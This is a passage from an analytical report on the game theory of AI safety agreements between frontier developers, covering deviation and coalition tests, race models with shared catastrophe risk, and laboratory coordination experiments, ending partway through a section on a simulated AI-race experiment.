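If every margin is positive, the assessor can then apply a test for unequal developers that Morris and Shin report. For each developer, the assessor finds the lowest probability that all the others will comply at which compliance is still that developer's best choice. If these belief thresholds add up to no more than 100%, universal compliance is robust, which means that even with a small chance that the payoffs differ from what the developers think, there is still an equilibrium in which they almost always comply.

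For two developers, this test is the same as comparing the products of their losses. For five identical labs, it requires a threshold of 20% or less, which matches the bottom row of the earlier table. In the running example, the thresholds add up to 375%. One lab at 75% would leave only 25% for the other four combined. Failing the test doesn't prove the agreement is fragile, because fewer than four others may be enough to make complying worthwhile.

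When payoffs are unequal, it may be impossible to say which equilibrium small errors would select. Morris and Shin describe a model of a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones. The outcome depends on how accurate the large trader's information is compared with everyone else's. An industry with one dominant lab could have the same problem. Unequal information alone does not always cause it. In another of their examples, three players have equal payoffs but two are much better informed than the third, and all three still make the choice that the uniform-belief rule gives.

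### How the most reckless developer sets the level

The weakest-link formula leaves out competition. A developer that is stricter than its rivals pays a cost, but it does not lose the market to them. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds this loss. Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has each developer choose how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. The loosest choice made by anyone determines the probability of a catastrophe, which costs every developer 1. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and a looser technology is a stronger competitor. Developer i's chance of winning is

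xᵢ^α / (sum of x^α over all developers)

where x is how loose a developer's restrictions are and α is how decisive an advantage is. With α = 3, a developer 10% looser than its only rival wins 57% of the time. With α = 30, it wins about 95% of the time.

In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all developers choose the same restrictions, even if they value the prize differently. The loosest developer's restrictions determine the danger everyone faces, so a stricter developer can loosen its own to match and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. Identical safety rules across an industry are therefore not evidence that the companies care equally about safety.

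A given level of restrictions can last if the developer that values winning most has no reason to loosen its own, because then no other developer has a reason to either. Otherwise the level fails, however cautious the others are. Having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium.

Polborn's example, in which danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, shows how much this matters. Suppose winning is worth 0.1 to each developer, a tenth of what a catastrophe costs it. The lowest probability of catastrophe that the developers can sustain is then:

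| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage from looseness (α = 3) | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Decisive advantage from looseness (α = 30) | 41.7% | 38.0% |

The figures for five developers come from Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium, which covers every possible loosening of a developer's restrictions. The paper's shorter formula covers only very small ones and gives 4.5% and 32%. Those levels are not equilibria, because a developer would gain from a larger loosening.

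If one of the five developers values winning at 0.5 while the others stay at 0.1, the lowest sustainable risk at α = 3 rises from 4.7% to about 18%, and all five choose the looser restrictions that produce it. If α is high enough, no restrictions last, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. The strength of the competitive advantage can therefore matter as much as how much the developers fear a disaster.

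The result assumes that loosening requires no investment. Polborn notes that if a more powerful technology also requires costly investment, developers with much less interest in winning may stay well behind the most eager one. Their restraint still doesn't reduce the danger, which depends only on the frontier developer.

### Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, two developers are the worst case as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. A catastrophe is just as fatal to a developer no matter how many others it destroys. But a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals, so the gain from recklessness shrinks faster than the loss as the number of developers grows.

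Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion. Each firm in their model divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which five teams with no information about capabilities cause a disaster more often than two such teams do.

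Polborn worked on both papers, and the difference comes from their assumptions. In the 2025 model, every developer has a product to sell, and the least safe product endangers everyone. The only drawback of restrictions is lost competitive strength, and an extra developer takes no resources from the others. In the 2026 model, firms race to be first and give up safety to gain speed. An assessor judging how a sixth lab would affect an agreement should therefore find out how it would compete. If coming first is worth a great deal and the newcomer would draw on the same supply of chips and researchers, the 2026 model fits better.

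The 2026 model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. This resembles Tan's "suicide region", except that in this model a change in the number of competitors can push firms into it.

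Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to the university's account, firms with few competitors may put some of the extra money into safety. An agreement that limits everyone's computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

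In the same account, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors' best response is to slow down as well. A leader's restraint might then start an agreement that simultaneous promises could not. But in Polborn's earlier model, a developer that restrained itself alone would lose ground.

### Leaders, followers and what they know

Developers also differ in capability, and their behavior depends on whether they know about these differences. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful military technology. It uses the set-up of Armstrong and colleagues, in which caution slows development, but adds luck.

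In the original model, the better performer always wins. Here, "decisiveness" determines how much a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 99% at 50.

When the two states learn each other's capabilities, they cut safety sharply if they are close and compete less if they are far apart, because cutting safety would then seldom change the winner. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.09 gives 0.1.

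Whether public knowledge is safer than secrecy depends on how often it reveals a wide gap between states rather than a narrow one, and on how strongly the states respond. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, coming first depends largely on luck, so close rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one. Armstrong and colleagues' earlier warning that information about capabilities increases the risk therefore applies mainly to decisive races between hostile rivals.

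One of their historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. In their opposite example, the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a narrow gap, and that discovery sped up the American satellite programme. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the model, so the examples don't test it.

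AI developers are partly in both situations, since they can compare released models but not internal ones. Before recommending that an agreement require disclosure of test scores, an assessor should estimate how close the leading developers are and how much a small lead is worth. If they are close and the first to release takes most of the market, it may be safer for the auditor to disclose only whether each developer ran the tests and acted on the results.

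In one extension of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for example during a test. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When neither knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser contributes as much to overall safety as the winner, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's safety matters (unless it was already at the maximum). An agreement that covers only the leading labs does not solve this problem if the followers' models are dangerous too.

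A laggard may still choose restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In this model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, refrains from using the risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that makes use of the inequality between leader and laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the two make different promises, the assessor has to calculate a separate deviation margin for each. For the laggard, the assessor compares what it would gain from the forbidden technology with the value of the shared discoveries. For the leader, the comparison is between what it would gain by withholding those discoveries and what it would lose if the laggard rejoined the race.

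## Checking what happens to the rest after one developer leaves

The deviation test shows whether a lab gains by leaving an agreement that all the others keep, but not whether the others would still want to comply afterwards. An assessor has to check this separately, because a lab can leave for reasons that the estimated payoffs don't include. A new owner may reject the agreement, a government may order a faster release, or a cash shortage may force one.

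### How many departures an agreement can absorb

Take the five labs again, with the same illustrative payoffs: 10 for testing and 8 for skipping if at least k of the other four test, and 0 and 6 if fewer do. After d departures, each remaining lab sees 4 − d others testing. It wants to stay as long as this number is at least k, so the agreement can absorb 4 − k departures:

| Others that must test (k) | Deviation margin | Departures the agreement can absorb |
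|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

The margin is 2 in every row, so the deviation test can't distinguish an agreement that survives three departures from one that ends after the first one.

Under unanimity (k = 4), suppose a new owner takes E out of the agreement:

1. A, B, C and D each see three others testing, but each needs four.
2. Each would get 0 by continuing to test and 6 by skipping, so each wants to leave even if it is certain that the other three will stay.
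3. All four leave as soon as they learn of E's exit, and every lab ends up with 6. A lab that learns of it late gets 0 until then.

This collapse takes a single step because all the labs have the same requirement. If their requirements differ, the agreement can unravel, with each exit making the next one worthwhile. Suppose A needs one other lab to test, B needs two, C three and D four. When E leaves, D sees only three others and leaves. C then sees two and leaves, B sees one and leaves, and A has no reason to test alone. An assessor who looked only at these four labs' average requirement, 2.5, would wrongly conclude that the agreement would survive E's exit. If C needed only two others, the chain would stop after D, and A, B and C would keep testing. The assessor should therefore estimate each lab's requirement and trace the chain from each possible first exit.

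Small risks that an outside shock will force a lab out add up across labs and years. If each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of being forced out each year (an illustrative figure), an agreement that needs all five has a 77% chance of lasting one year and a 28% chance of lasting five years. If the agreement can survive one departure, those chances rise to 98% and 68%.

### When the benefit reaches a lab that leaves

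An agreement that can survive without a lab may also tempt that lab to leave. In the running example, T is 8, which includes an expected loss of 4 from the danger that skipping the tests creates. If the four labs that still test publish the faults they find, the fifth can look for those faults in its own model without running the tests. Its expected loss from this danger then falls to 1, which raises T to 11. The lab now does better by free-riding, which means benefiting from an agreement without doing its share.

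If k = 3, the other four labs keep testing after one leaves. If a second lab left, the remaining three would each see only two others testing and would stop too, so the second lab to leave would soon get 6 instead of 10. Four labs can therefore stay while one free-rides, but each of the five would prefer to be the free-rider, and the payoffs don't determine which one it will be.

If k = 4, the first exit ends the agreement. The lab that leaves gets 11 until the others respond and 6 after that. With a discount factor of 0.8 a quarter, the drop to 6 is enough to deter a lab from leaving if the others respond within seven quarters. Unanimity can therefore prevent deliberate free-riding, but it also means one forced exit ends the agreement.

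Some treaties deliberately use the threat of collapse. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, describes one that protects a shared natural resource. If the signatories cannot agree on a remedy for a violation, any of them may give notice, and the whole agreement ends nine months later. A minimum-participation clause, which makes an agreement depend on enough parties joining, uses a similar threat.

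If one exit restarts the race, a lab's reason to leave depends on the lead it can build first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this reasoning to agreements between states, and judges stability by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the renewed race. It argues that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, even though a state could abandon it suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. The argument is qualitative, so the assessor still has to estimate the size of the lead.

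### Groups that leave together

Labs can also plan a joint departure. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. A self-enforcing agreement among them must be a Nash equilibrium, but that is not enough, because a group may find a joint deviation that benefits all its members.

In the running example, suppose A and B leave together and each loses only 1 through liability instead of 4 (again, illustrative numbers), because neither stands out as much. Each then gets 10 + 6 − 4 − 1 = 11, compared with 8 for leaving alone. The agreement passes the deviation test for every lab but fails when A and B can leave together.

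In 1959 Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium, in which no group of any size can make its members better off by leaving together. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this too strict, because an agreement can fail the test over a joint deviation that some of the deviating members would not carry out. Suppose A and B discuss leaving together, but A would get 12 by staying while B leaves, because B's more cautious customers would move to A. A then has reason to encourage B to leave while staying in the agreement itself. If B foresees this, it expects to get 8 by leaving alone, so it stays.

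A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group of the deviators would gain by making a further self-enforcing deviation from it. Suppose A and B plan to leave the agreement together. If A would get 12 by staying while B leaves, A would abandon the plan, so the pair doesn't threaten coalition-proofness. If A would get only 10, both would leave as planned and the agreement would fail.

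Coalition tests can also rule out a bad equilibrium. In the original example, where no pair gains by leaving, five labs that all skip testing could start testing together and raise their payoffs from 6 to 10. None would then want to go back to skipping, so universal skipping is not coalition-proof. As before, this assumes that the labs actually act together rather than only promise to.

### Parties that behave unexpectedly

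*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) proposes a stricter test for groups. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate together in a way that makes even one member better off. Here k is the size of the coalition, not the number of other labs that must test. The test therefore covers a player who can control, threaten or pay the others.

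Suppose A would get 16 by leaving with B, but B would get only 9. B would get 10 by staying, so it has no reason to leave. But A could pay B 2, which would leave A with 14 and B with 11. The assessor should look for arrangements like this when one developer owns part of another or sells it computing power.

Immunity, unlike resilience, concerns the players who don't deviate. An equilibrium is t-immune if no player who keeps to it is worse off when up to t others deviate, whatever their reasons. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient because no coalition of any size gains by leaving, but it isn't even 1-immune because a single exit hurts everyone who stays. A unanimous testing agreement has the same structure until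 the other labs respond. Each lab gets 10 if all of them stay, but if one leaves, it gets 8 and the rest get 0.

An agreement can hold after a lab leaves without being immune to the departure. Suppose k = 3 and the lab that leaves takes business worth 1.5 from each of the four that stay. Each remaining lab's payoff falls from 10 to 8.5. That is still more than the 8 it could get by skipping testing, so the agreement holds, but it is not 1-immune because the remaining labs are worse off. After enough losses like this, they may no longer want to stay.

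Immunity is worth testing because players may be irrational or may value things the assessor has overlooked. Halpern's example is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users could download files whether or not they shared any. Almost 70% shared nothing, as a standard calculation would predict, but the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. The users behind those hosts may have enjoyed supplying music. A lab's leaders may similarly care more about prestige or loyalty to a government than the assessor supposes. Unusual preferences can also help an agreement, for example if a lab would test its models even when no other lab does.

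An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if it is k-resilient and t-immune. A Nash equilibrium is only (1, 0)-robust, and Halpern warns that equilibria with any stronger combination don't exist in general. A mediator who collects information from every player and tells each what to do can make them possible. If there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can replace the mediator by exchanging messages, without knowing one another's payoffs. Protection against one self-interested deviator and one faulty party therefore requires at least seven players. If everyone can broadcast to the whole group, five players are enough for a close approximation.

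These theorems are about exchanging information the players already have. A safety auditor also inspects models, and five labs cannot replace that inspection by talking to each other.

### How large a self-enforcing coalition can be

If some labs will stay outside, the assessor can look for a coalition size at which no member wants to leave (internal stability) and no outsider wants to join (external stability). d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) developed this test in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* for cartels whose members restrict output to raise the price, while firms outside sell as much as they like at the higher price. In that setting, a firm wants to leave or join if it would earn more by doing so.

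Outsiders always earn more than members in this model. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's remark that firms give a merger's promoter "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". This doesn't mean that every cartel will dissolve, because a member that leaves makes the cartel smaller and lowers the price, so it earns less than outsiders did before it left.

D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms. A cartel of one is internally stable. If an outsider wants to join, the cartel of two is also internally stable, because the new member prefers being inside and all firms are alike. Repeating this step eventually produces a cartel that no outsider wants to join, or one that includes every firm. The stable cartel can still be small. In one of the paper's examples, it has exactly three members whenever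 the industry has at least four firms.

Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. His model, which FAO sets out for countries that reduce pollution, can also describe labs that contribute to safety work from which they all benefit. If total effort is Q, a lab that contributes q gets

wQ − cq²/2

An outsider considers only its own benefit and contributes w/c. A coalition of m members maximises their joint benefit, so each member contributes m times as much. With five labs and illustrative values of w = 1 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

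| Members (m) | Effort of each member | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | – |

A member that leaves gets the outsider's payoff in the row above. Leaving a coalition of five raises its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5, and leaving a coalition of four raises it from 9 to 10.5. In a coalition of three, a member gets 6.5 either way and has no reason to leave. Unravelling that starts with full membership therefore stops at three. In general, a member is willing to stay when

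(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0

so at most three labs cooperate, whatever the values of w and c and however many labs there are.

The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members reduce their effort. After the first exit, each of the other four cuts its effort from 5 to 4, which is too little to deter a lab from leaving. The members can't credibly threaten a larger cut, because in this model they always do what is best for the coalition that remains.

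Even so, three labs out of five achieve 45% of the total gain from full membership. In FAO's version with ten countries, three members achieve only about 12%. Barrett (1994) concludes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties of this kind can do little when many countries share a resource. At least by this calculation, the frontier AI industry is small enough for a partial coalition to be worth having.

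The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. FAO lists other versions in which the stable coalition ranges from nobody to everybody, although a large group holds together only when full cooperation would gain little. Unlike the countries in the model, a lab outside the agreement can take the members' customers, which makes leaving more attractive. But benefits in Barrett's model rise smoothly with effort, whereas in the testing agreement with k = 3, a second exit would destroy the benefit, and this threat keeps four labs in the agreement.

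Larger coalitions are also possible if members choose how long their agreement lasts. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a model in which a small coalition may prefer a short agreement, hoping that more countries will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested has to accept a stricter limit in the next negotiation. A country therefore has a reason to join, since it expects the rest to reach a worse agreement if it stays out.

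Harstad also separates participation from compliance. Compliance can be harder to achieve because a country decides whether to join at the beginning but decides every day whether to comply, and a defector can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. A lab that announces its exit alerts its rivals immediately, while one that stays a member and secretly skips the tests does not. A coalition that passes the membership test therefore still has to pass the test for detection lags.

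### What one lab's choice does to the race

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint reduces the danger when its rivals keep racing. Its numbers are one author's illustrative calibration. Several of the main inputs, including an 18-month race among three companies with a 75% probability of catastrophe, come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

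The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. Safety knowledge grows with time, so labs that move slowly have more of it when they reach each level of capability.

Gan calculates a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole race, and a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to about 1.39. A hurdle of 1% a month means that the month must lower this figure by 0.01. For N racing labs, the hurdle is

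Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle come from discounting. Another 0.50 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize contributes 7.5, which brings the total to about 8.3% a month.

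A common rule would set the same research share for every lab. No lab could then gain a head start, and the rule would take the whole hazard into account, so its hurdle is only the 0.25% for discounting:

| | Hurdle per month | Share of computing for research | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
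| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule fails the deviation test because a lab gains by breaking it. Suppose one of three labs raises its research share to 7.7% while the other two stay at 0.06%. By Gan's formulas, it finishes in 30 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 90%. Its expected payoff rises by about 69%, even though the industry's probability of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 22%. The other two labs would also gain by speeding up, so the rule needs outside enforcement or a credible threat of retaliation.

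Gan also works out what happens when only one lab restrains itself and its two rivals choose their best responses:

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, all at the same share | Part of the full reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

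A lab that stays after both rivals leave therefore still reduces the danger, but by less than a third as much as a rule that binds all three.

Rivals don't always slow down when one lab shows restraint. If the restraint is small, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. This threshold is 3 for three labs, which is exactly the ratio in the calibration, and 15 for five labs. With five labs and a prize below that threshold, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up. Whether competitors slow down when one firm commits to caution, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim, therefore depends on the prize and the number of firms.

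The calibration can't show that commercial competition causes real labs to race, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would devote 50% of their computing to research. The share of the gap in catastrophe risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which Gan changes the model. The share is over 90% if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if Gan first makes the labs take full account of the hazard they create. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

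Below a probability of about 11.8%, the assumed race does not arise at any strength of contest, because discounting and the neglected hazard alone push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a race at full speed. Labs in the model also choose their research share only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they cannot punish a rival that speeds up.

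### Open publication and the White House accord

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. Any lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it would gain no lead. It would also take into account all the hazard its research added, since that research would advance the whole industry.

But a lab could defect from this arrangement by using its rivals' findings while delaying or withholding its own. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research would restore the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. An assessor would have to apply the deviation test to publication instead of speed, and a lab may find it easier to hide an unpublished result than an early release.

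A signatory of the White House accord can race without breaking it. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on research lowers the probability to 4.1%. The model doesn't measure how well the accord's audits would work, but if audits made safety research more productive instead of raising the safety share, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

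## How people and language models choose in experiments

Risk dominance and the uniform-belief rule both rest on assumptions about how people choose when they doubt one another. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying volunteers to play coordination games. In 2026, researchers reported similar experiments framed as an AI race, with people and with language models as players.

### Weakest-link games in groups and pairs

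Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied the weakest-link game, in which the lowest choice in a group limits what everyone gets. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design and the results. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned the lowest choice in the group. A student's payoff in dollars was

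0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

Choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort. The uniform-belief rule predicts this drop. Choosing one level higher is worthwhile only if there is more than a 50% chance that everyone else will do so too, and under the rule that chance is about 7% in a group of 15. For the higher choice to be worthwhile, a student who thought the others chose independently would have had to be about 95% sure that each of them would make it.

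The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, so they evidently understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the students dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. A testing agreement that worked well when tests were cheap may therefore do badly once they become expensive. However, these students had also seen effort collapse before it became free, and that experience may have influenced their later choices.

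Some of the same students later played in pairs (in one case a group of three) for the same payoffs. With a fixed partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had just failed to do so in a large group. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. For two players with these payoffs, the uniform-belief rule favours neither high nor low effort. But students with a fixed partner had a reason to choose high effort, since they could hope that their partner would follow. According to Crawford, only students in fixed pairs seemed to be trying to influence later rounds.

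The frontier AI industry is larger than a pair and smaller than these large groups, so neither result applies to it directly. Like the fixed pairs, though, frontier developers meet the same rivals repeatedly.

In a related experiment, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort was high and their own effort was close to it. Within ten rounds, almost all of these groups settled at their initial median, even though every player would have earned the most if all had chosen 7. A common safety threshold may therefore stay at its opening level if one lax developer cannot determine the danger for everyone. If one can, the large weakest-link groups are the better comparison, and their effort fell to the lowest level wherever it started.

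### Growing a group from a small core

In experiments published in 2006, the economist Roberto Weber started with small groups that coordinated well, then slowly added members who knew the group's history. Some of these groups kept choosing high effort at sizes where groups that start large usually fail to coordinate.

Two labs could start a testing agreement in the same way and admit others once they had a track record. But people waiting to join Weber's groups were not competing with the members. A lab outside a testing agreement can take customers from the labs inside it, so the first members must be able to bear that loss until the others join. That would be easy in the running example with two labs, because no lab is outside the agreement. With five labs that all depend on one another, the first two would each get 0 for testing while the other three skipped.

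### Stag hunts with different payoffs

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants. The participants could not communicate, and most met a new partner each round. In the two treatments where cooperating was risk-dominant, nearly everybody cooperated by the eighth round. Where defecting was risk-dominant, cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. From these data and their own new experiment, the economists conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to cooperate.

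The belief threshold is more useful as a continuous measure than as a cutoff at 50%. In the eighth round of the pooled data, a threshold 10 percentage points lower was associated with a roughly 18-point higher probability of cooperating. Once Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for this relationship, whether the threshold was above or below 50% made no detectable difference. An assessor should therefore treat a threshold of 55% as only slightly worse than one of 45%, even though compliance is risk-dominant only at the lower threshold.

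In one of the pooled treatments, 40 people in four sessions played a game with the same payoffs as the running example after rescaling. In the first round, 47% of them cooperated. That is well below the belief threshold of 75%, so defecting was the better choice, and by the eighth round only 20% cooperated. No session had more than 50% cooperation in that round.

The belief threshold leaves a lot unexplained about how people choose. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) compared three games that all have a threshold of 80%. The next table puts the games' payoffs on the scale of the running example, with R = 10 and S = 0, and gives the share of players who cooperated in the pooled data. The first row includes 64 people who played the same game in a later experiment.

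| Lone defector (T) | Both defect (P) | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 2.7 | 75% | 71% |
| 8.9 | 4.4 | 70% | 55% |
| 7.8 | 8.9 | 53% | 31% |

Battalio and colleagues studied the size of the incentive, meaning how much a player gains by making the better choice instead of the worse one. This incentive is largest in the bottom row of the table, where players moved furthest towards defection. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes a follow-up that separates this incentive from relative risk. A larger incentive had no effect when the relative spread of the two choices' payoffs stayed the same, but many more players took the safer choice when its relative risk fell. In the table, defecting pays either 9.3 or 2.7 in the top row but 7.8 or 8.9 in the bottom row, so it carries little risk there.

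On this account the running example is unpromising for cooperation, because skipping the tests yields 8 or 6 while testing yields 10 or 0. But the pooled data include a counterexample, another game with a 75% threshold, in which defecting earned the same whatever the other player did and 56% of players still cooperated in the eighth round. The experiments also differed in their procedures, which may explain some of this. For instance, cooperation was higher in experiments where the same two people were likely to meet more often.

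Caution about money does not seem to explain the failures. When some experimenters paid participants in lottery tickets, a method designed to make people indifferent to risk, cooperation rates did not change. Context did affect cooperation. In the new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, participants played sixteen stag hunts at once, and for thresholds in the middle of the range they cooperated less than people who had played one game at a time.

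### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A common safety threshold can also be harder to meet when people are unsure where it lies. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in 2012 with climate change in mind. Members of a group could each pay towards preventing a catastrophe, which would strike if their total fell below a threshold. Groups generally avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but mostly failed when they knew only the range it lay in. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did much less harm.

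An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose five labs can each hold back by up to 10 steps, and each lab loses 1 point for every step it holds back. Unless the labs hold back by at least 25 steps in total, a disaster happens and each lab loses 20 points. If each holds back by 5 steps, a lab that cuts its share to 4 saves 1 point and loses 20. No lab gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. Nobody holding back is also an equilibrium, since no lab can prevent the disaster alone.

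Now suppose the required total could be anywhere from 0 to 50 steps, with every value equally likely. The average is still 25, but each step now reduces the chance of disaster by only 2 percentage points. A lab that takes a step gives up 1 and gains only 0.4 from the lower risk, so no lab holds back. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a game with a good equilibrium into a prisoner's dilemma, because all five labs would do better if each held back by 10 steps, giving up 10 to avoid a certain loss of 20.

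AI developers are in a similar position, because no test can yet show exactly which level of capability is dangerous. A developer that goes slightly past the agreed level adds only a little risk, as far as anyone can tell, and keeps the whole commercial benefit. Writing an exact test score into the agreement makes a breach easier to recognise and punish, but it does not restore the developer's own reason to stop, because the danger might begin at a different level.

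Better measurement could restore the labs' reason to hold back. In the example, holding back becomes an equilibrium again once the labs can narrow the range to less than 20 steps. Research that locates the danger would therefore help the agreement more than research showing that a disaster would be even worse than expected, unless the loss is so large that a small change in its probability outweighs the cost of a step. In the example, the loss would have to exceed 50 for each lab.

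### People in a simulated AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the task. Each played a company racing one rival. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

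The rewards were in an experimental currency:

- Two safe players each earned 1 in a round, and two unsafe players each earned 2.
- If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.
- The player in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level.

A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

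As calculated earlier, safe and unsafe play are both equilibria in this game when the maximum risk is between 0.515 and 0.921. The 60% and 90% groups are both in that range, but at 60% a player should choose safety only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be safe, while at 90% it needs only 3% confidence. If participants had reasoned this way, the 90% group would have been much safer.

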